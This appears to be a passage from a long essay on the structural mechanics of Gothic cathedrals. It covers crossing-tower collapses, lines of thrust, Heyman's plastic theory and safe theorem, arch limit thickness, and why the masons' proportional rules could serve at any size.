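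The masters built the nave vault to start at 52 braccia, as they had agreed in 1392, though its top ended up at about 78 braccia, or 46 metres. Other architects put up the crossing tower after a conference in 1490. The cathedral still stands, so Mignot was wrong that it would certainly fall. But its survival doesn't show that the buttresses were enough on their own, because iron rods tie the piers together below the vaults and take some of the thrust. It also doesn't show that the masters' reasons were right. Historians have nonetheless come to judge the masters less harshly. In *A New Perspective on "Ars" and "Scientia"*, Gray (2026) stresses how much people from different countries and generations worked together on the site.

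### Towers that fell

If masons learned from experience, they should have learned most from collapses. Stalley thinks that in England they often did not, and that crossing towers are the clearest case. The falls he mentions, with Beauvais left for its own section, include these:

| Date | Building | What fell | Known or suspected cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1125 | Cluny, Burgundy | Part of the nave vault | Unknown, but masons probably added flying buttresses when they rebuilt it |
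| 1219 | Beverley, northern England | Tower | Masons piled on weight although the piers were cracking |
| 1230s | Lincoln | Part of the crossing tower | Piers too light for the tower |
| 1322 | Ely | Crossing tower | Poor foundations suspected |
| 1332 | Kilkenny, Ireland | Crossing tower | Unknown |

Cluny's vault and Ely's tower were Romanesque, the style before Gothic, but the builders who had to respond when they fell faced the same mechanics as in Gothic buildings.

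At Beverley, the craftsmen kept building even after gaping cracks opened and marble columns split from top to bottom. According to a medieval account, they cared more about adornment than strength. At Ely, the monks saw the danger in time to stop using the choir next to the tower, and nobody was there when the tower fell.

The fall at Lincoln shows why masons got such poor feedback about towers. The master who designed the slender crossing piers finished them about forty years before the collapse and never saw the result of his choice. A successor decided to put a tower on top, but he could not judge how much the piers would bear. Medieval writers also tended to explain a fall by somebody's character, which would have taught a mason nothing about piers. One chronicler blamed the arrogance of Lincoln's builders, and another told a story in which the tower fell just as a canon was denouncing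 the bishop from the pulpit.

Some builders did learn from collapse. After the tower at Ely fell, the builders dug carefully for firm foundations and replaced the four piers with eight, which carry a wide timber octagon instead of a heavy stone tower. They had apparently concluded that the ground was the problem, and modern engineers largely agree. Temco's *The Foundations of English Cathedrals* attributes most of the falls of English crossing towers between the eleventh and thirteenth centuries to misjudged ground. Temco estimates from the soil under six cathedrals that tower piers not founded on rock sink 14 to 21 centimetres on average, and nave piers about 7. The arches between them have to absorb the difference. A rule that sets wall thickness as a fraction of the span does not account for the soil, so a master who followed it perfectly could still lose his tower.

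Cracks also give less warning of collapse in a tower than in a solid wall. Heyman (2025) calculates in *Towers and Bells* how far each can lean before it cracks and before it overturns. Compared with a solid wall, a thin-walled hollow tower can lean further before it cracks but less far before it overturns.

### What the survivors can tell us

Six cathedrals are far too few to give a failure rate. That would require a count of all the vaults and towers that medieval masons built, including those that have vanished, and nobody seems to have made one. The evidence comes mostly from buildings that still stand, which makes the rules look better than they were. Suppose masons built 100 vaults on buttresses a fifth of the span deep, and 30 fell. A visitor today would find 70 such vaults, all standing, and might conclude that a fifth was perfectly safe.

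Rebuilding and repair hide more failures. The central towers of several English cathedrals look like medieval successes because later builders replaced the ones that fell. A casual survey would also count the towers at Peterborough and York as survivors. At Peterborough, the architect George Gilbert Scott warned in 1874 that the tower was in a dangerous state, and the cathedral ignored him. *Peterborough Cathedral*, an account of Scott's connection with the building, relates that the tower cracked and began to move on 3 January 1883. Workmen took it down stone by stone, and Scott's successor rebuilt it to the old design with the same stones. At York, the engineering firm Arup found that Norman walls beneath the crossing piers were breaking up. Arup's *York Minster, York, UK* describes how its engineers enlarged the footings and tied them together with concrete and drilled rods.

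The same caution applies to the most impressive examples. *Technical Challenges in the Construction of Gothic Vaults* cites Hagia Sophia in Istanbul, which has withstood many severe earthquakes since the sixth century, as evidence of how safe masonry is. But the first dome fell in 558, and according to Stalley, builders later propped up the church with flying buttresses and other supports.

Masons had the same problem, since they too copied buildings that were still standing, although they would have heard about recent collapses nearby. Copying survivors is a sensible way to find proportions that work, but it shows little about how often they fail, because a proportion that failed three times in ten would still leave plenty of examples to copy.

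Many surviving Gothic buildings are far from collapse, which supports the masons' rules. The upper flyers at Mallorca, for example, have spread by no more than about a third of the distance that would bring them down. If masons had usually built close to the limit and only the lucky buildings had survived, we would expect most survivors to be only just stable. With margins like these, buttresses that were slightly too small would rarely have caused a collapse. Builders in different countries also settled on similar proportions.

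This is a good reply for vaults with ordinary buttresses on firm ground, and I expect a full count would support it there. It is weak for crossing towers, which usually failed for reasons the rules didn't cover. One well-studied cathedral with exceptionally large buttresses cannot show what margins were typical.

### A theory, or precedents without reasons?

Huerta holds that the masons had a real theory. In *Geometry and equilibrium* he argues that Gothic builders were right to rely on form to keep a building in balance, and that their proportional rules are essentially correct. The rival view is that a rule only summarized what had stood before. Pons comes close to this view when he describes how the experience of masters became building rules over the centuries, along with the adage that a building that works will also work at twice the size.

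Some of the rules go beyond precedent. Derand's construction correctly makes the buttress deeper for a flatter arch, even one flatter than any in the churches already built successfully. A rule that uses a fixed fraction of the span also gives an answer for a span that nobody has tried. Relying on it means assuming that shape matters and size does not, which is true for most masonry.

The way masters argued favours the other view. Gil's colleagues could not say why a vault needed the buttress they gave it. At Milan, experts differed by a factor of two over the depth of a buttress, and nobody produced a principle to settle it. They appealed to a French church, the strength of the local stone and the authority of Aristotle, and finally the administrators took a vote. In the Milan minutes, *scientia* meant the geometry of the triangle, which set the height of the vaults. If the masters had had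 a theory connecting geometry with thrust, they would probably have used it in this dispute.

The masons seem to have had a sound general principle without knowing why it worked. They could use it to size a buttress for a new span, but it gave them no way to tell that a tower on the same piers was a different kind of problem, one that depended on the weight above and the soil below.

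## Why does a masonry arch stand?

The experts at Milan could not settle their quarrel over the buttresses because none of them could work out how forces travel through stone. Robert Hooke, an English scientist who helped Christopher Wren with the mechanics of his buildings, found a way to do this in 1675. Huerta quotes him: "As hangs the flexible line, so but inverted will stand the rigid arch."

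A chain has no stiffness and can only pull along its own length. If you hang it from two nails, it settles into the one curve in which the pulls between its links balance its weight, called a catenary. If you turn this curve upside down and keep the weights the same, every pull becomes a push of the same size, and the forces still balance. An arch of this shape would need only pushes to hold it up, and stone resists pushes very well.

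Few old arches are catenaries, and most are made up of circular arcs. In 1697 the mathematician David Gregory wrote that when an arch of some other shape stands, it is because "in its thickness some catenaria is included". According to Huerta, he added that such an arch would fall if it were very thin and its parts were polished. In 1748 Giovanni Poleni applied the idea to the dome of St Peter's in Rome. He hung a loaded chain as a model of the dome and found that the inverted curve lay between the dome's inner and outer surfaces.

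### The line of thrust

We can also find the curve without a chain, by adding up forces stone by stone. The half-arch from the earlier example weighs 100 kN and needs a horizontal push of 40 kN at the crown. Suppose it consists of ten voussoirs of 10 kN each. The push enters the top voussoir horizontally. That stone's weight adds 10 kN downwards, so the force passed to the next stone slopes down by 10 parts in 40. After the second stone it slopes by 20 parts in 40, and at the foot by 100 in 40. The line through the points where the force crosses each joint is the line of thrust.

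An arch has infinitely many possible lines of thrust. The formula *H* × *r* = *W* × *a* gives the thrust only after we choose where the force passes through the crown and the foot. If the crown is half a metre thick, the force could pass through its lower edge, 5 metres above the foot, giving a thrust of 40 kN, or through its upper edge, 5.5 metres up, giving 36 kN. It could also pass through the crown at any height in between, and through the foot at any point across its thickness. Each choice gives a different line, and the forces balance in all of them.

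Mathematicians were slow to recognise this freedom. In eighteenth-century England they assumed the curve of forces had to follow the intrados. Huerta credits John Robison, a professor in Edinburgh, with overturning this assumption in 1800. Robison imagined a string of magnetised stones hanging like a chain. If the stones touch only at points, the arch they form when inverted will fall under the smallest extra load. But if they touch over some thickness, the curve of forces can shift a little under the load and still pass through every joint.

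### Arches that fold

In 1695, the French mathematician Philippe de La Hire assumed that voussoirs were perfectly smooth. Smooth stones can push on each other only at right angles to the joint, which led to the absurd result that the stones at the foot of a semicircular arch would have to be infinitely heavy. La Hire knew that real stones do not slide so easily. Once engineers allowed for friction, they needed another explanation of how arches fall.

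In 1732 the French engineer Danyzy showed by experiment that an arch collapses by folding, as its stones turn about their edges. In *Extrait du Mémoire de M. Danyzy, sur la Poussée des Voûtes*, he set out to find how hard, and in what direction, the voussoirs push on the piers, and how thick a pier must be for its own weight to balance that push.

The line of thrust explains the folding. When the force crosses a joint near the middle, it presses the two faces together over most of their area. The contact area shrinks as the force moves towards an edge. When the force reaches the edge, the stones touch only there and can turn about it. Engineers call such a joint a hinge.

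An arch can have three hinges and still stand. With one at the crown and one at each springing, it consists of two stiff pieces leaning on each other. These form a triangle with the ground, and a triangle cannot change shape unless a side bends or breaks. A fourth hinge divides the arch into three stiff pieces, which form a four-sided frame with the ground, and a four-sided frame with loose corners folds easily. To form this mechanism, the four hinges must alternate between the extrados and the intrados, because neighbouring joints have to open in opposite directions.

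This is why cracks in an arch are usually harmless. When the supports spread a little, three hinges open, the arch settles into the slightly wider gap, and it stands as securely as before.

### The search for the real line

Nineteenth-century engineers could draw lines of thrust for bridges and whole churches, but many wanted to know which line was the real one. Elastic theory, which they had developed mainly for iron and steel, seemed to give the answer. It treats the arch as a continuous, slightly springy curved beam. The engineer calculates how each part would deform under each possible set of forces and chooses the only set for which the deformed parts still fit together and meet the supports.

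Elastic theory also supplied a test of safety, the middle-third rule. Suppose a force *N* presses on each metre of the arch's width, across a joint of thickness *t*, at a distance *e* from the middle of the joint. If the stone is elastic, the stress at the two edges is

(*N* / *t*) × (1 ± 6*e* / *t*).

When the force is in the middle, both edges carry the same stress. When *e* reaches *t*/6, the stress at the far edge drops to zero. If the force moves further out, the joint opens at that edge, because a masonry joint can resist almost no tension. Engineers therefore required the line of thrust to stay within the middle third of the thickness.

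But a joint can open without failing. For example, a force of 100 kN on a joint 1 metre thick gives an average stress of 0.1 newtons per square millimetre. If the force acts 0.4 metres from the middle, far outside the middle third, the joint opens and only a strip 0.3 metres deep stays in contact. The highest stress rises to 0.67, while a medium sandstone crushes at about 20. Boothby and Coronelli point out that a line of thrust outside the middle third causes neither local nor general failure, and that the rule cannot explain why so many arches stand with their lines outside it. Under its own weight, a semicircular arch spanning 18 metres would need a ring about 3.5 metres thick to satisfy the rule, although a ring just over 1 metre thick can stand.

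The search for the real line had a deeper problem, which Heyman explains with a four-legged table. Suppose a square table carries 400 newtons at its centre. For the forces to balance, opposite legs must carry equal loads, and the four loads must add up to 400. So two opposite legs can carry 100 + *x* each and the other two 100 − *x* each, with *x* anywhere between −100 and 100. An elastic calculation on a perfectly flat floor gives 100 newtons for every leg. A real table on a pavement rocks, because one leg is a fraction of a millimetre clear of the ground. Two opposite legs then carry 200 newtons each and the other two carry nothing, and a nudge may swap the pairs.

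A cathedral stands on piers that have settled by unequal amounts that nobody can predict, so it presents the same problem as the table. The calculated line of thrust is correct for an arch on ideal supports, which no builder has ever had. Angelillo and Huerta Fernández (2018), in *Preface*, an introduction to a set of papers on historic buildings, call the elastic treatment of arches a huge step backwards. Many engineers kept drawing lines of thrust anyway. In the 1930s, when old bridges had to be checked for heavier road vehicles, engineers repeated earlier tests on voussoir arches and saw that cracks changed the elastic results substantially. Computers nonetheless made elastic models of masonry popular again in the 1960s.

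### From steel frames to stone

The solution came from engineers who worked on steel. Between the 1930s and the 1950s, they developed plastic theory, a way to work out how a frame could collapse without finding the actual forces in it.

The table shows why this works. Suppose its legs are made of a soft metal, so that each starts to squash at 110 newtons and keeps resisting with that force as it shortens. If the table rocks, the load puts 200 newtons on each of two legs, so they squash. After a fraction of a millimetre the other two legs reach the ground and carry part of the load, and the table stands. The designer only had to check that a state with 100 newtons in each leg was possible, even if that state never occurs. With glass legs of the same strength, the same check would not show that the table is safe, because the first two legs would shatter before the others reached the ground.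 Plastic theory therefore needs a material that gives way gradually.

Steel can give way without breaking, and Heyman learned the theory on steel. He belonged to the Cambridge team under J. F. Baker that worked out the plastic analysis of steel frames, took his doctorate in 1949 and then spent a year at Brown University with William Prager, a leading theorist of plasticity. A masonry arch can adjust as the soft-legged table does, even though stone is nearly as brittle as glass, because its joints can open and turn while the stones stay whole.

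Kooharian was the first to apply plastic theory to this kind of arch, in *Limit Analysis of Voussoir (Segmental) and Concrete Archs* (1952). He found that the arch's strength depends mainly on the depth of the voussoirs and on how the permanent weight is spread along it. Heyman, following a hint from Prager, extended the idea to masonry in general and applied it to Gothic churches in his article "The Stone Skeleton" (1966).

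Heyman made three assumptions about masonry:

- **It has no strength in tension.** A joint opens as soon as anything tries to pull it apart. Mortar does hold the stones together a little, so this assumption usually errs on the safe side.
- **It has unlimited strength in compression.** The stones never crush. The average stresses in Gothic buildings are so low that this is usually close to the truth, though less so at a hinge.
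- **The stones do not slide on each other.** The friction coefficient of masonry is about 0.5, so a stone slips only if the force leans more than about 27 degrees away from the perpendicular to the joint. In the thinnest semicircular arch that can stand, the greatest lean is about 22 degrees, at the springing.

Engineers had used much the same assumptions for a century or more, often without stating them. Heyman saw that they were exactly what the theorems of plastic theory required. *Where does the plastic theory itself fall short?* covers the cases where these assumptions fail.

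### Why is one line enough?

The most useful of these theorems is the safe theorem. For an arch, it means that if anyone can find a line of thrust that balances the loads and lies entirely within the masonry, the arch will not collapse under those loads, even if the actual thrust follows a different line.

This is true even if the real forces follow a worse line than the one we found. To see why, suppose that the arch starts to fall anyway. The stones cannot crush or slide, so the arch can only fold at hinges. At each hinge, the two faces of a joint stay in contact at one edge and separate everywhere else.

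Along the line that we found, the two stones at every joint push against each other at some point between the edges. When a joint opens, the stones move apart at that point, so the push acts in the direction of the movement and does positive work. If the line passes exactly through the hinge, the push does no work, so the work is never negative.

These forces balance the weights of the stones, and when forces balance, the total work they do in any small movement is zero. The pushes at the joints do positive work or none, so the weights must do negative work or none. This means the movement raises the stones' center of gravity or leaves it at the same height. An arch at rest has no source of energy to lift its stones, so it cannot start to fall.

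Similarly, a brick on a table stays where it is, however unevenly it presses on the table, because its centre must rise before it can tip over. In the argument about the arch, we used the line of thrust only to prove that every possible way of folding would lift the stones, so it does not matter which line the real forces follow.

The safe theorem has a counterpart for collapse. If the arch could move on some set of hinges so that its weights on the whole go down, it will fall. Heyman calls this the unsafe theorem, because an engineer who calculates a collapse load from a guessed set of hinges will usually get too high a figure. Another set may bring the arch down under a smaller load. According to a third theorem, the largest load that the safe theorem shows to be safe equals the smallest load that the unsafe theorem shows to cause collapse, so an engineer who gets the same figure from both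 methods has found the collapse load.

The safe theorem explains how masons could build well without knowing the forces in their buildings, which modern engineers do not know either. The master's job was to provide a shape with enough room for a line of thrust. When a pier sinks by a few centimetres, the real line may jump from one side of a joint to the other, but the arch hardly changes shape, so a line that fitted inside it before still fits.

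In his technical autobiography, *Skeletons*, Heyman sums up plastic theory in one sentence: "If a structure can stand, then it will." He has not changed his mind in the sixty years since his article. In the second edition of his book, also called *The Stone Skeleton* and published in print in 2026, he stops looking for the "actual" state of a building and studies how it could collapse, so that collapse can be avoided. The architect Colin Kerr, reviewing the book in *Book Reviews and Articles* for ASCHB, a British association for the conservation of historic buildings, reports that the essential content of the first edition needed no revision. Kerr also quotes a warning from the preface that engineers with the wrong theory now condemn buildings that have stood for centuries, which leads to expensive and damaging repairs. Other engineers have taken up Heyman's method. Nanayakkara (2025), in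 *Thrust layouts in masonry gravity structures*, says the safe theorem gave engineers the confidence to use lines of thrust in everyday practice.

### How thick must a semicircular arch be?

A semicircular arch of uniform thickness that carries only its own weight shows how the theorem leads to a rule about proportions. Let *R* be the radius to the middle of the ring.

One possible line of thrust passes through the middle of the ring at the crown and at both springings. Between these points it cannot follow the circle, because a hanging chain does not form a circle. It runs inside the middle of the ring, and the gap is widest at the haunches, the parts of the arch between crown and springing, where it reaches 10.5 per cent of *R* about 54 degrees from the crown. To contain this line, half the ring's thickness would have to be at least as large as that gap, so the ring would have to be about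 21 per cent of *R* thick.

But we can choose a better line. If we raise it at the crown and move it outwards at the springings until it touches the extrados at both places, it also moves outwards at the haunches. A ring of about half the thickness, 10.7 per cent of *R*, is then enough to contain it.

The limit thickness is the least thickness at which an arch of a given shape can contain a line of thrust. Around 1730 the French engineer Couplet calculated it for a semicircular arch as just over 10 per cent of the radius, with a small numerical error. It is about 1/18 of the clear span, so a semicircular arch that spans 18 metres must be at least about 1 metre thick.

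At this thickness only one line fits. It touches the extrados at the crown, the intrados at both haunches and the extrados at both springings, which makes five hinges. Four are enough for an arch to collapse, but this one has five because it is symmetrical and both sides reach their limit together. If the ring were any thinner, no line would fit, and the arch would fall as soon as the builders removed the centring, with the crown dropping and pushing the haunches outwards.

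An arch at its limit thickness is no use in practice, because the slightest error in shape or extra load would bring it down. Heyman therefore uses a geometrical factor of safety, which is the actual thickness divided by the limit thickness. According to Huerta, this factor is usually 2 for arches, and sometimes 3, so the 18-metre arch should be 2 or 3 metres thick.

Engineers who check only stress can badly misjudge an arch's safety. Huerta calculates that this arch must be 80 millimetres thicker than the limit to keep the stress in a medium sandstone below a fifth of its crushing strength. An arch 1.08 metres thick would therefore pass a normal stress check while on the verge of collapse.

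At 2 metres, the arch has room for many lines of thrust, so the thrust can take a range of values. In 1773 Charles-Augustin de Coulomb showed how to find the ends of such a range by trying every possible position of the hinges. For this arch, in stone that weighs 20 kN per cubic metre, the thrust on each metre of wall can be between about 190 and 320 kN. The steepest line gives the smallest thrust and the flattest line the largest. When the supports give way slightly, as they usually do, the arch cracks and the thrust falls to the lower end of the range.

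### What happens under a load in one place?

A weight hung on a chain pulls it down into a kink and makes the rest straighter. The line of thrust in an arch behaves like the same chain turned upside down, so a heavy load in one place makes the line rise towards the extrados beneath the load and sink towards the intrados elsewhere.

Suppose the load stands on the left half of the 2-metre arch, a quarter of the way across the span. At first the line of thrust has room to move and nothing visible happens. As the load grows, the line reaches the extrados under the load and approaches the intrados on both haunches. Finally it also touches the extrados at the right-hand springing. Only one line now fits, with four hinges on alternate sides, and the arch has become a mechanism. The part under the load goes down and the other side goes up. Balancing the forces gives a collapse load of about 500 kN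 per metre of the arch's width.

The same method shows how much more load a thicker arch can carry. At its limit thickness of 1 metre, the arch can carry no extra load at the crown. At 1.5 metres it folds under a crown load of about 130 kN per metre of width, or 14 per cent of its own weight. At 2 metres it folds under about 460 kN, more than a third of its weight. A 3-metre arch can carry more than its own weight at the crown, and under that much load the crushing of stone at the hinges starts to matter. The first extra half-metre adds far less strength than the second, so an arch only slightly thicker than its limit is much less safe than it looks.

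These figures illustrate both theorems. For any load below 460 kN at the crown, we can draw a line of thrust inside the 2-metre ring, so the arch is safe. For any greater load, the arch can hinge in a way that lowers the combined centre of gravity of the load and the stones, so it falls.

A load in the right place can also make an arch safer. The line of thrust in an evenly loaded arch is a smooth curve, so it cannot closely follow the sharp point of a Gothic arch. A weight at the tip puts a kink in the line there, matching the shape of the arch. Huerta thinks Gothic builders knew this and that their heavy carved keystones had a structural purpose. The Devil's Bridge at Martorell in Spain has a small tower on top of its thin pointed arch, and he warns that it might be dangerous for restorers to take the tower down, even if they meant to rebuild it.

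### From the arch to the buttress

A cross vault is a curved surface, so a single line of thrust cannot describe the forces in it. But we need only one possible set of forces, and we can choose a simple one. We can imagine the webs cut into narrow strips that run from rib to rib. Each strip is a shallow arch, which can stand if a line of thrust fits inside it. The strips push on the diagonal ribs from both sides. Their sideways pushes along the church largely cancel, and the rest combine with the weight of the stone into a force that runs down inside the rib to the corner of the bay.

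In Heyman's account, the ribs carry high stresses because the webs meet there at a crease, where their forces concentrate. This partly supports Viollet-le-Duc in the old dispute over whether ribs carry load. But the vault's safety doesn't depend on who was right about the actual forces, because the vault stands if the forces in some arrangement balance and stay inside the masonry.

At the foot of the vault, the rib curves down towards the vertical, but the force in it still slopes outwards, as it does at the springing of a semicircular arch. With nothing behind the rib, this force would pass outside the masonry. Masons filled the pocket between the vault and the wall with rubble. Heyman describes the line of thrust as escaping from the rib into this filling, and it then passes through the wall to the buttress.

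If the church has aisles, the thrust passes next into a flying buttress, or flyer. Its upper surface is usually straight, and a straight line can run from end to end inside the stone. The harder the vault pushes, the straighter the line of thrust in the flyer becomes, so such a flyer can take any push that does not crush it. A push that is too small is more dangerous. Heyman explains that when the outer buttress moves away from the church, hinges open in the flyer, which then needs a minimum push from the vault to stay up. The vault at Mallorca supplies more than four times this minimum.

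The last part is the outer buttress, which is 6 metres deep in the earlier made-up example. The line of thrust reaches the ground 1 metre inside its outer edge, so the buttress is safe. A shallower buttress would have a narrower base and weigh less, and it would tip over at a depth of just under 5 metres. The 6-metre buttress therefore has a geometrical factor of safety of only about 1.2. To reach a factor of 2, it would have to be almost 10 metres deep.

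For the theorem to cover the whole building, a single set of forces must fit from the crown of the vault to the ground. The thrust that leaves the vault must be the same thrust that passes through the flyer and enters the buttress. If an engineer assumed a small thrust when checking the buttress and a large one when checking the flyer, both checks could succeed without proving that the whole building stands.

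The rubble behind the vault also allows a thinner buttress. Huerta compares two designs for a semicircular barrel vault, a vault shaped like a long tunnel, both with a geometrical factor of safety of 3. One vault is bare, and the other has its haunches filled with good masonry up to half the vault's height, so that only the upper part acts as a free-standing arch. This shorter arc is much closer to the shape of a hanging chain, so its limit thickness is far smaller. The filled vault can be a quarter as thick as the bare one, and its thrust is lower by nearly the same factor. For a buttress as tall as the span, the thickness needed falls from nearly a third of the span to nearly a quarter, and the whole design takes 40 per cent less masonry. The Renaissance rules make buttresses close to a third of the span, and the Gothic rules make them close to a quarter.

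## Why could the same proportions serve at any size?

If a buttress is a quarter as deep as the vault's span, it is 2.5 metres deep for a 10-metre span and 10 metres deep for a 40-metre span. Most of the masons' rules set sizes in proportion like this. Galileo argued in *Dialogues Concerning Two New Sciences* (1638) that such rules must be wrong.

Galileo's main example is a beam that sticks out from a wall. If we double its length, width and depth, it weighs eight times as much, and the weight acts twice as far from the wall, so its turning effect there is 16 times as great. The beam's resistance to breaking is proportional to the area of its cross-section times its depth, so it is only 4 × 2 = 8 times as great. Relative to its load, the beam is half as strong. At ten times the original size it would be a tenth as strong, and at some size it must snap under its own weight.

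Galileo was right about how strength changes with size, and the argument here relies only on that. He misjudged how a beam breaks, because he thought it turned about its lower edge and overlooked the compression in its lower part. Coulomb gave the first full account of bending only in 1773.

If every length in a stone pier grows by a factor of *k*, the pier's weight grows by *k*³ and the area that carries it by *k*², so the stress grows by *k*. Engineers call this the square-cube law. Galileo concluded that nobody could build "ships, palaces, or temples of enormous size", and that a much larger animal would need bones so thick that it would look monstrous.

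Many historians of engineering thought this refuted the masons' methods, and Huerta collects examples. In 1939 William Parsons wrote of a "vicious circle of ignorance", because the old builders could neither test their materials nor calculate the forces in a building. Edoardo Benvenuto called the belief that similar structures behave alike a persistent prejudice that began to weaken only with Galileo. Huerta answers that it is unreasonable to think a wrong approach produced buildings that have lasted for centuries. That argument is weaker than it sounds, since we see only the buildings that survived, but his argument from mechanics is much better.

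### Doubling a buttress

The square-cube law is about strength, but masonry usually fails by losing stability. We can see how stability changes with size by treating the made-up buttress from the earlier sections, which is 6 metres deep, as a solid block 30 metres tall with the thrust at the top. We then double every length in the church, including the thickness of the vault.

| | Original | Doubled |
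|---|---|---|
| Weight of the buttress | 5,000 kN | 40,000 kN |
| Thrust | 340 kN | 2,720 kN |
| Height of the thrust | 30 m | 60 m |
| Overturning effect (thrust × height) | 10,200 kN m | 163,200 kN m |
| Stabilising effect (weight × half the depth) | 15,000 kN m | 240,000 kN m |
| Stabilising ÷ overturning | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| Average stress at the base | 0.6 N/mm² | 1.2 N/mm² |

The thrust, *H* = *W* × *a* / *r*, grows as fast as the weight, because *W* grows by a factor of *k*³ while *a* and *r* both grow by *k* and cancel out. Every force in the church therefore grows by *k*³ and every lever arm by *k*, so the overturning and stabilising effects both grow by *k*⁴ and their ratio stays the same. The line of thrust scales with the building, so if it fitted inside the masonry before, it still does.

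This is why the limit thickness of a semicircular arch is a fraction of its span, about 1/18, rather than a fixed number of metres. It is also why a model arch made of small blocks can show whether a full-size arch will stand, though not whether its stone will crush.

Builders relied on this more than Galileo's readers realised. Huerta compares the domes of San Biagio in Montepulciano, St Peter's in Rome and Florence cathedral. The first spans 14 metres and the other two 42, yet their proportions are very similar. He remarks that it is hard to guess a building's size from a plan without a scale.

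### How big could a masonry arch be?

Galileo's law still applies to the stress, so beyond some size strength must become the limiting factor. Huerta calculates that size for a semicircular arch.

The 18-metre arch of medium sandstone needs only about 80 millimetres beyond its limit thickness to be strong enough. At the limit thickness, the force at each foot passes through the edge of the stone, so the arch needs an extra strip there, wide enough to carry the force. Half the arch weighs about 300 kN per metre of width, and Huerta allows a stress of 4 N/mm², which gives a strip of roughly 80 millimetres.

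The strip becomes more important as the arch grows. Let *s* be the span, *t* the thickness, *γ* the weight of a cubic metre of stone and *σ* the allowed stress. Half the arch weighs roughly *γ* × (π*s*/4) × *t*, so the strip is that weight divided by *σ*. With a geometrical factor of safety of 2, the arch has a spare thickness of *t*/2. The strip uses up all of the spare thickness when

*γ*π*s* / (4*σ*) = 1/2, so *s* = 2*σ* / (π*γ*).

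For the medium sandstone, the limiting span is about 127 metres (Huerta gives 128). Below that span, an arch that satisfies the stability rule is more than strong enough. Above it, the builder has to make the arch thicker relative to its span, as Galileo said. If the stone were loaded to its full crushing strength, the limit would be five times as large, about 640 metres. At an 18-metre span, the size of the main vault at Mallorca, the strip needs only about a seventh of the spare thickness.

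Some bridge designs had much longer spans than the cathedrals. A bridge at Trezzo in northern Italy, built in the 1370s, spanned 72 metres, and nobody built a longer masonry arch until after 1900. Around 1500 Leonardo da Vinci designed a 240-metre bridge over the Golden Horn in Istanbul, and in his notes he expressed concern only about the centring. The engineer Fritz Stüssi analysed the design in 1953, found a greatest stress of 10 N/mm², and judged that it could have been built. That stress would be too high for the medium sandstone with its usual margin, but not for a strong stone.

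Huerta also tabulates the average stress in the most heavily loaded parts of some very large buildings:

| Building | Average stress (N/mm²) |
|---|---|
| Columns, Toussaint church, Angers | 4.4 |
| Main piers, Panthéon, Paris | 2.9 |
| Main piers, Hagia Sophia | 2.2 |
| Main piers, Mallorca | 2.2 |
| Main piers, St Peter's, Rome | 1.7 |
| Main piers, Beauvais | 1.3 |

He concludes that stresses in historic masonry are at least ten times lower than the crushing strength. That is true at Beauvais if the stone is as strong as medium sandstone. In the columns at Angers, a stress of 4.4 would be more than a fifth of that strength, so their builder must have used stronger stone or accepted a smaller margin. Huerta thinks builders could have made St Peter's three times as large. They could have enlarged a church with columns like those at Angers much less.

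Huerta attributes the persistence of Galileo's objection partly to how engineers are taught. Since Claude-Louis Navier's lectures of 1826, they have mostly calculated stresses and compared them with the strength of the material. An engineer who takes this approach to a cathedral may try to make it safer by removing weight, which lowers the stress. At Mallorca that could be disastrous, because the heavy loads above the slender columns keep them steady.

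### What does change with size?

The scaling argument holds only if every length grows in the same proportion and all the forces come from the weight of the masonry. Even then, it doesn't rule out dangers that depend on stress.

The ground is the most serious of these. The original buttress in the table presses on its base with an average of 0.6 N/mm², or 600 kN per square metre. Stone carries that easily, but a firm clay may safely bear only 200 or 300 kN per square metre, so masons spread the load with wider footings. To keep the pressure constant, the area of a footing must grow by *k*³, so a church twice as large needs footings about 2.8 times as wide.

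If the footings only double in size, the pressure under them doubles. On uniform, springy soil, a footing sinks roughly in proportion to the pressure times its width, so it sinks four times as far, and a buttress leans at twice the angle. The arch can tolerate only the same angle as before, because its shape has not changed. An exact copy of a successful church, built at twice the size on the same soil, could therefore collapse.

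A slender pier can also buckle, or bow sideways, under a load too small to crush it. The load needed to buckle a pier grows with the fourth power of its thickness and shrinks with the square of its height. Enlarging every dimension of the building by a factor of *k* therefore multiplies the buckling load by *k*², but it multiplies the load on the pier by *k*³, so the margin shrinks just as it does for crushing. Buckling is one proposed explanation for the collapse at Beauvais.

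By contrast, a larger building of the same shape is safer in the wind. Wind pressure does not come from the masonry, so when a building grows in proportion, the wind's overturning effect grows by *k*³ and the stabilising effect of the weight by *k*⁴.

Making a building taller without making it wider reduces its stability in wind. If a wall's height doubles and its thickness stays the same, the wind pushes on twice the area at twice the average height, so its turning effect is four times as great. The wall's weight only doubles, so its margin against overturning halves. Lechler's habit of keeping the same wall thickness at any height makes sense for the thrust of a vault, but a freestanding wall 30 metres tall would have half the margin against wind of one 15 metres tall.

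### Thin vaults and Gil's square root

The scaling argument does not apply to the masons' vaults, because they did not make them thicker as the spans grew. According to *Design and Analysis of Cross Vaults Along History*, by Gaetani, Monti and colleagues, builders could cover spans of 10 to 15 metres with rib vaults only 20 centimetres thick. With constant thickness, the thrust grows only by a factor of *k*², and the buttress depth needs to grow only by the square root of *k*, as in Rodrigo Gil's formula.

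If the vault gets thicker in proportion to its span, the same block calculation, *d*² = 2*H* / (*γw*), supports making the buttress depth *d* a fixed fraction of the span. When every dimension is multiplied by *k*, the thrust *H* grows by a factor of *k*³ and the buttress width *w* by a factor of *k*, so *d* also grows by a factor of *k*.

Keeping the thickness constant as the span grows also reduces the vault's own safety margin. The limit thickness of any arch is a fixed fraction of its span, so a 20-centimetre web has half the geometrical factor of safety when its span doubles.

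Gaetani and colleagues tried Gil's formula on vaults with the rib pattern of Salamanca cathedral, whose nave spans 13 metres. It agreed with Derand's construction only for spans of about 9 to 13 metres, giving deeper buttresses below that range and relatively slimmer ones above it. They note that masters may have used the formula only for a limited range of spans. *Geometry and equilibrium* instead treats Gil's rules as a refinement for cases where fixed proportions do not apply, such as thin late Gothic vaults and the walls of towers. These views are compatible. A square-root formula fitted to vaults of ordinary size would be useful within that range and would have the right form for thin vaults beyond it, though Gil could not have known how far to trust it.

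### Testing the rules on one arch

Knowing that a fixed fraction can work at any size does not tell us whether a particular fraction is big enough. *Analysis of Some Historical Sizing Rules for Archwall-Piers Systems*, by Aita, Barsotti and Bennati, tests six rules on the same structure, a semicircular arch with a 10-metre span and a thickness of 1.67 metres that carries a heavy wall and stands on piers 13.3 metres high. They took these dimensions from one of Gil's rules, then varied only the pier thickness.

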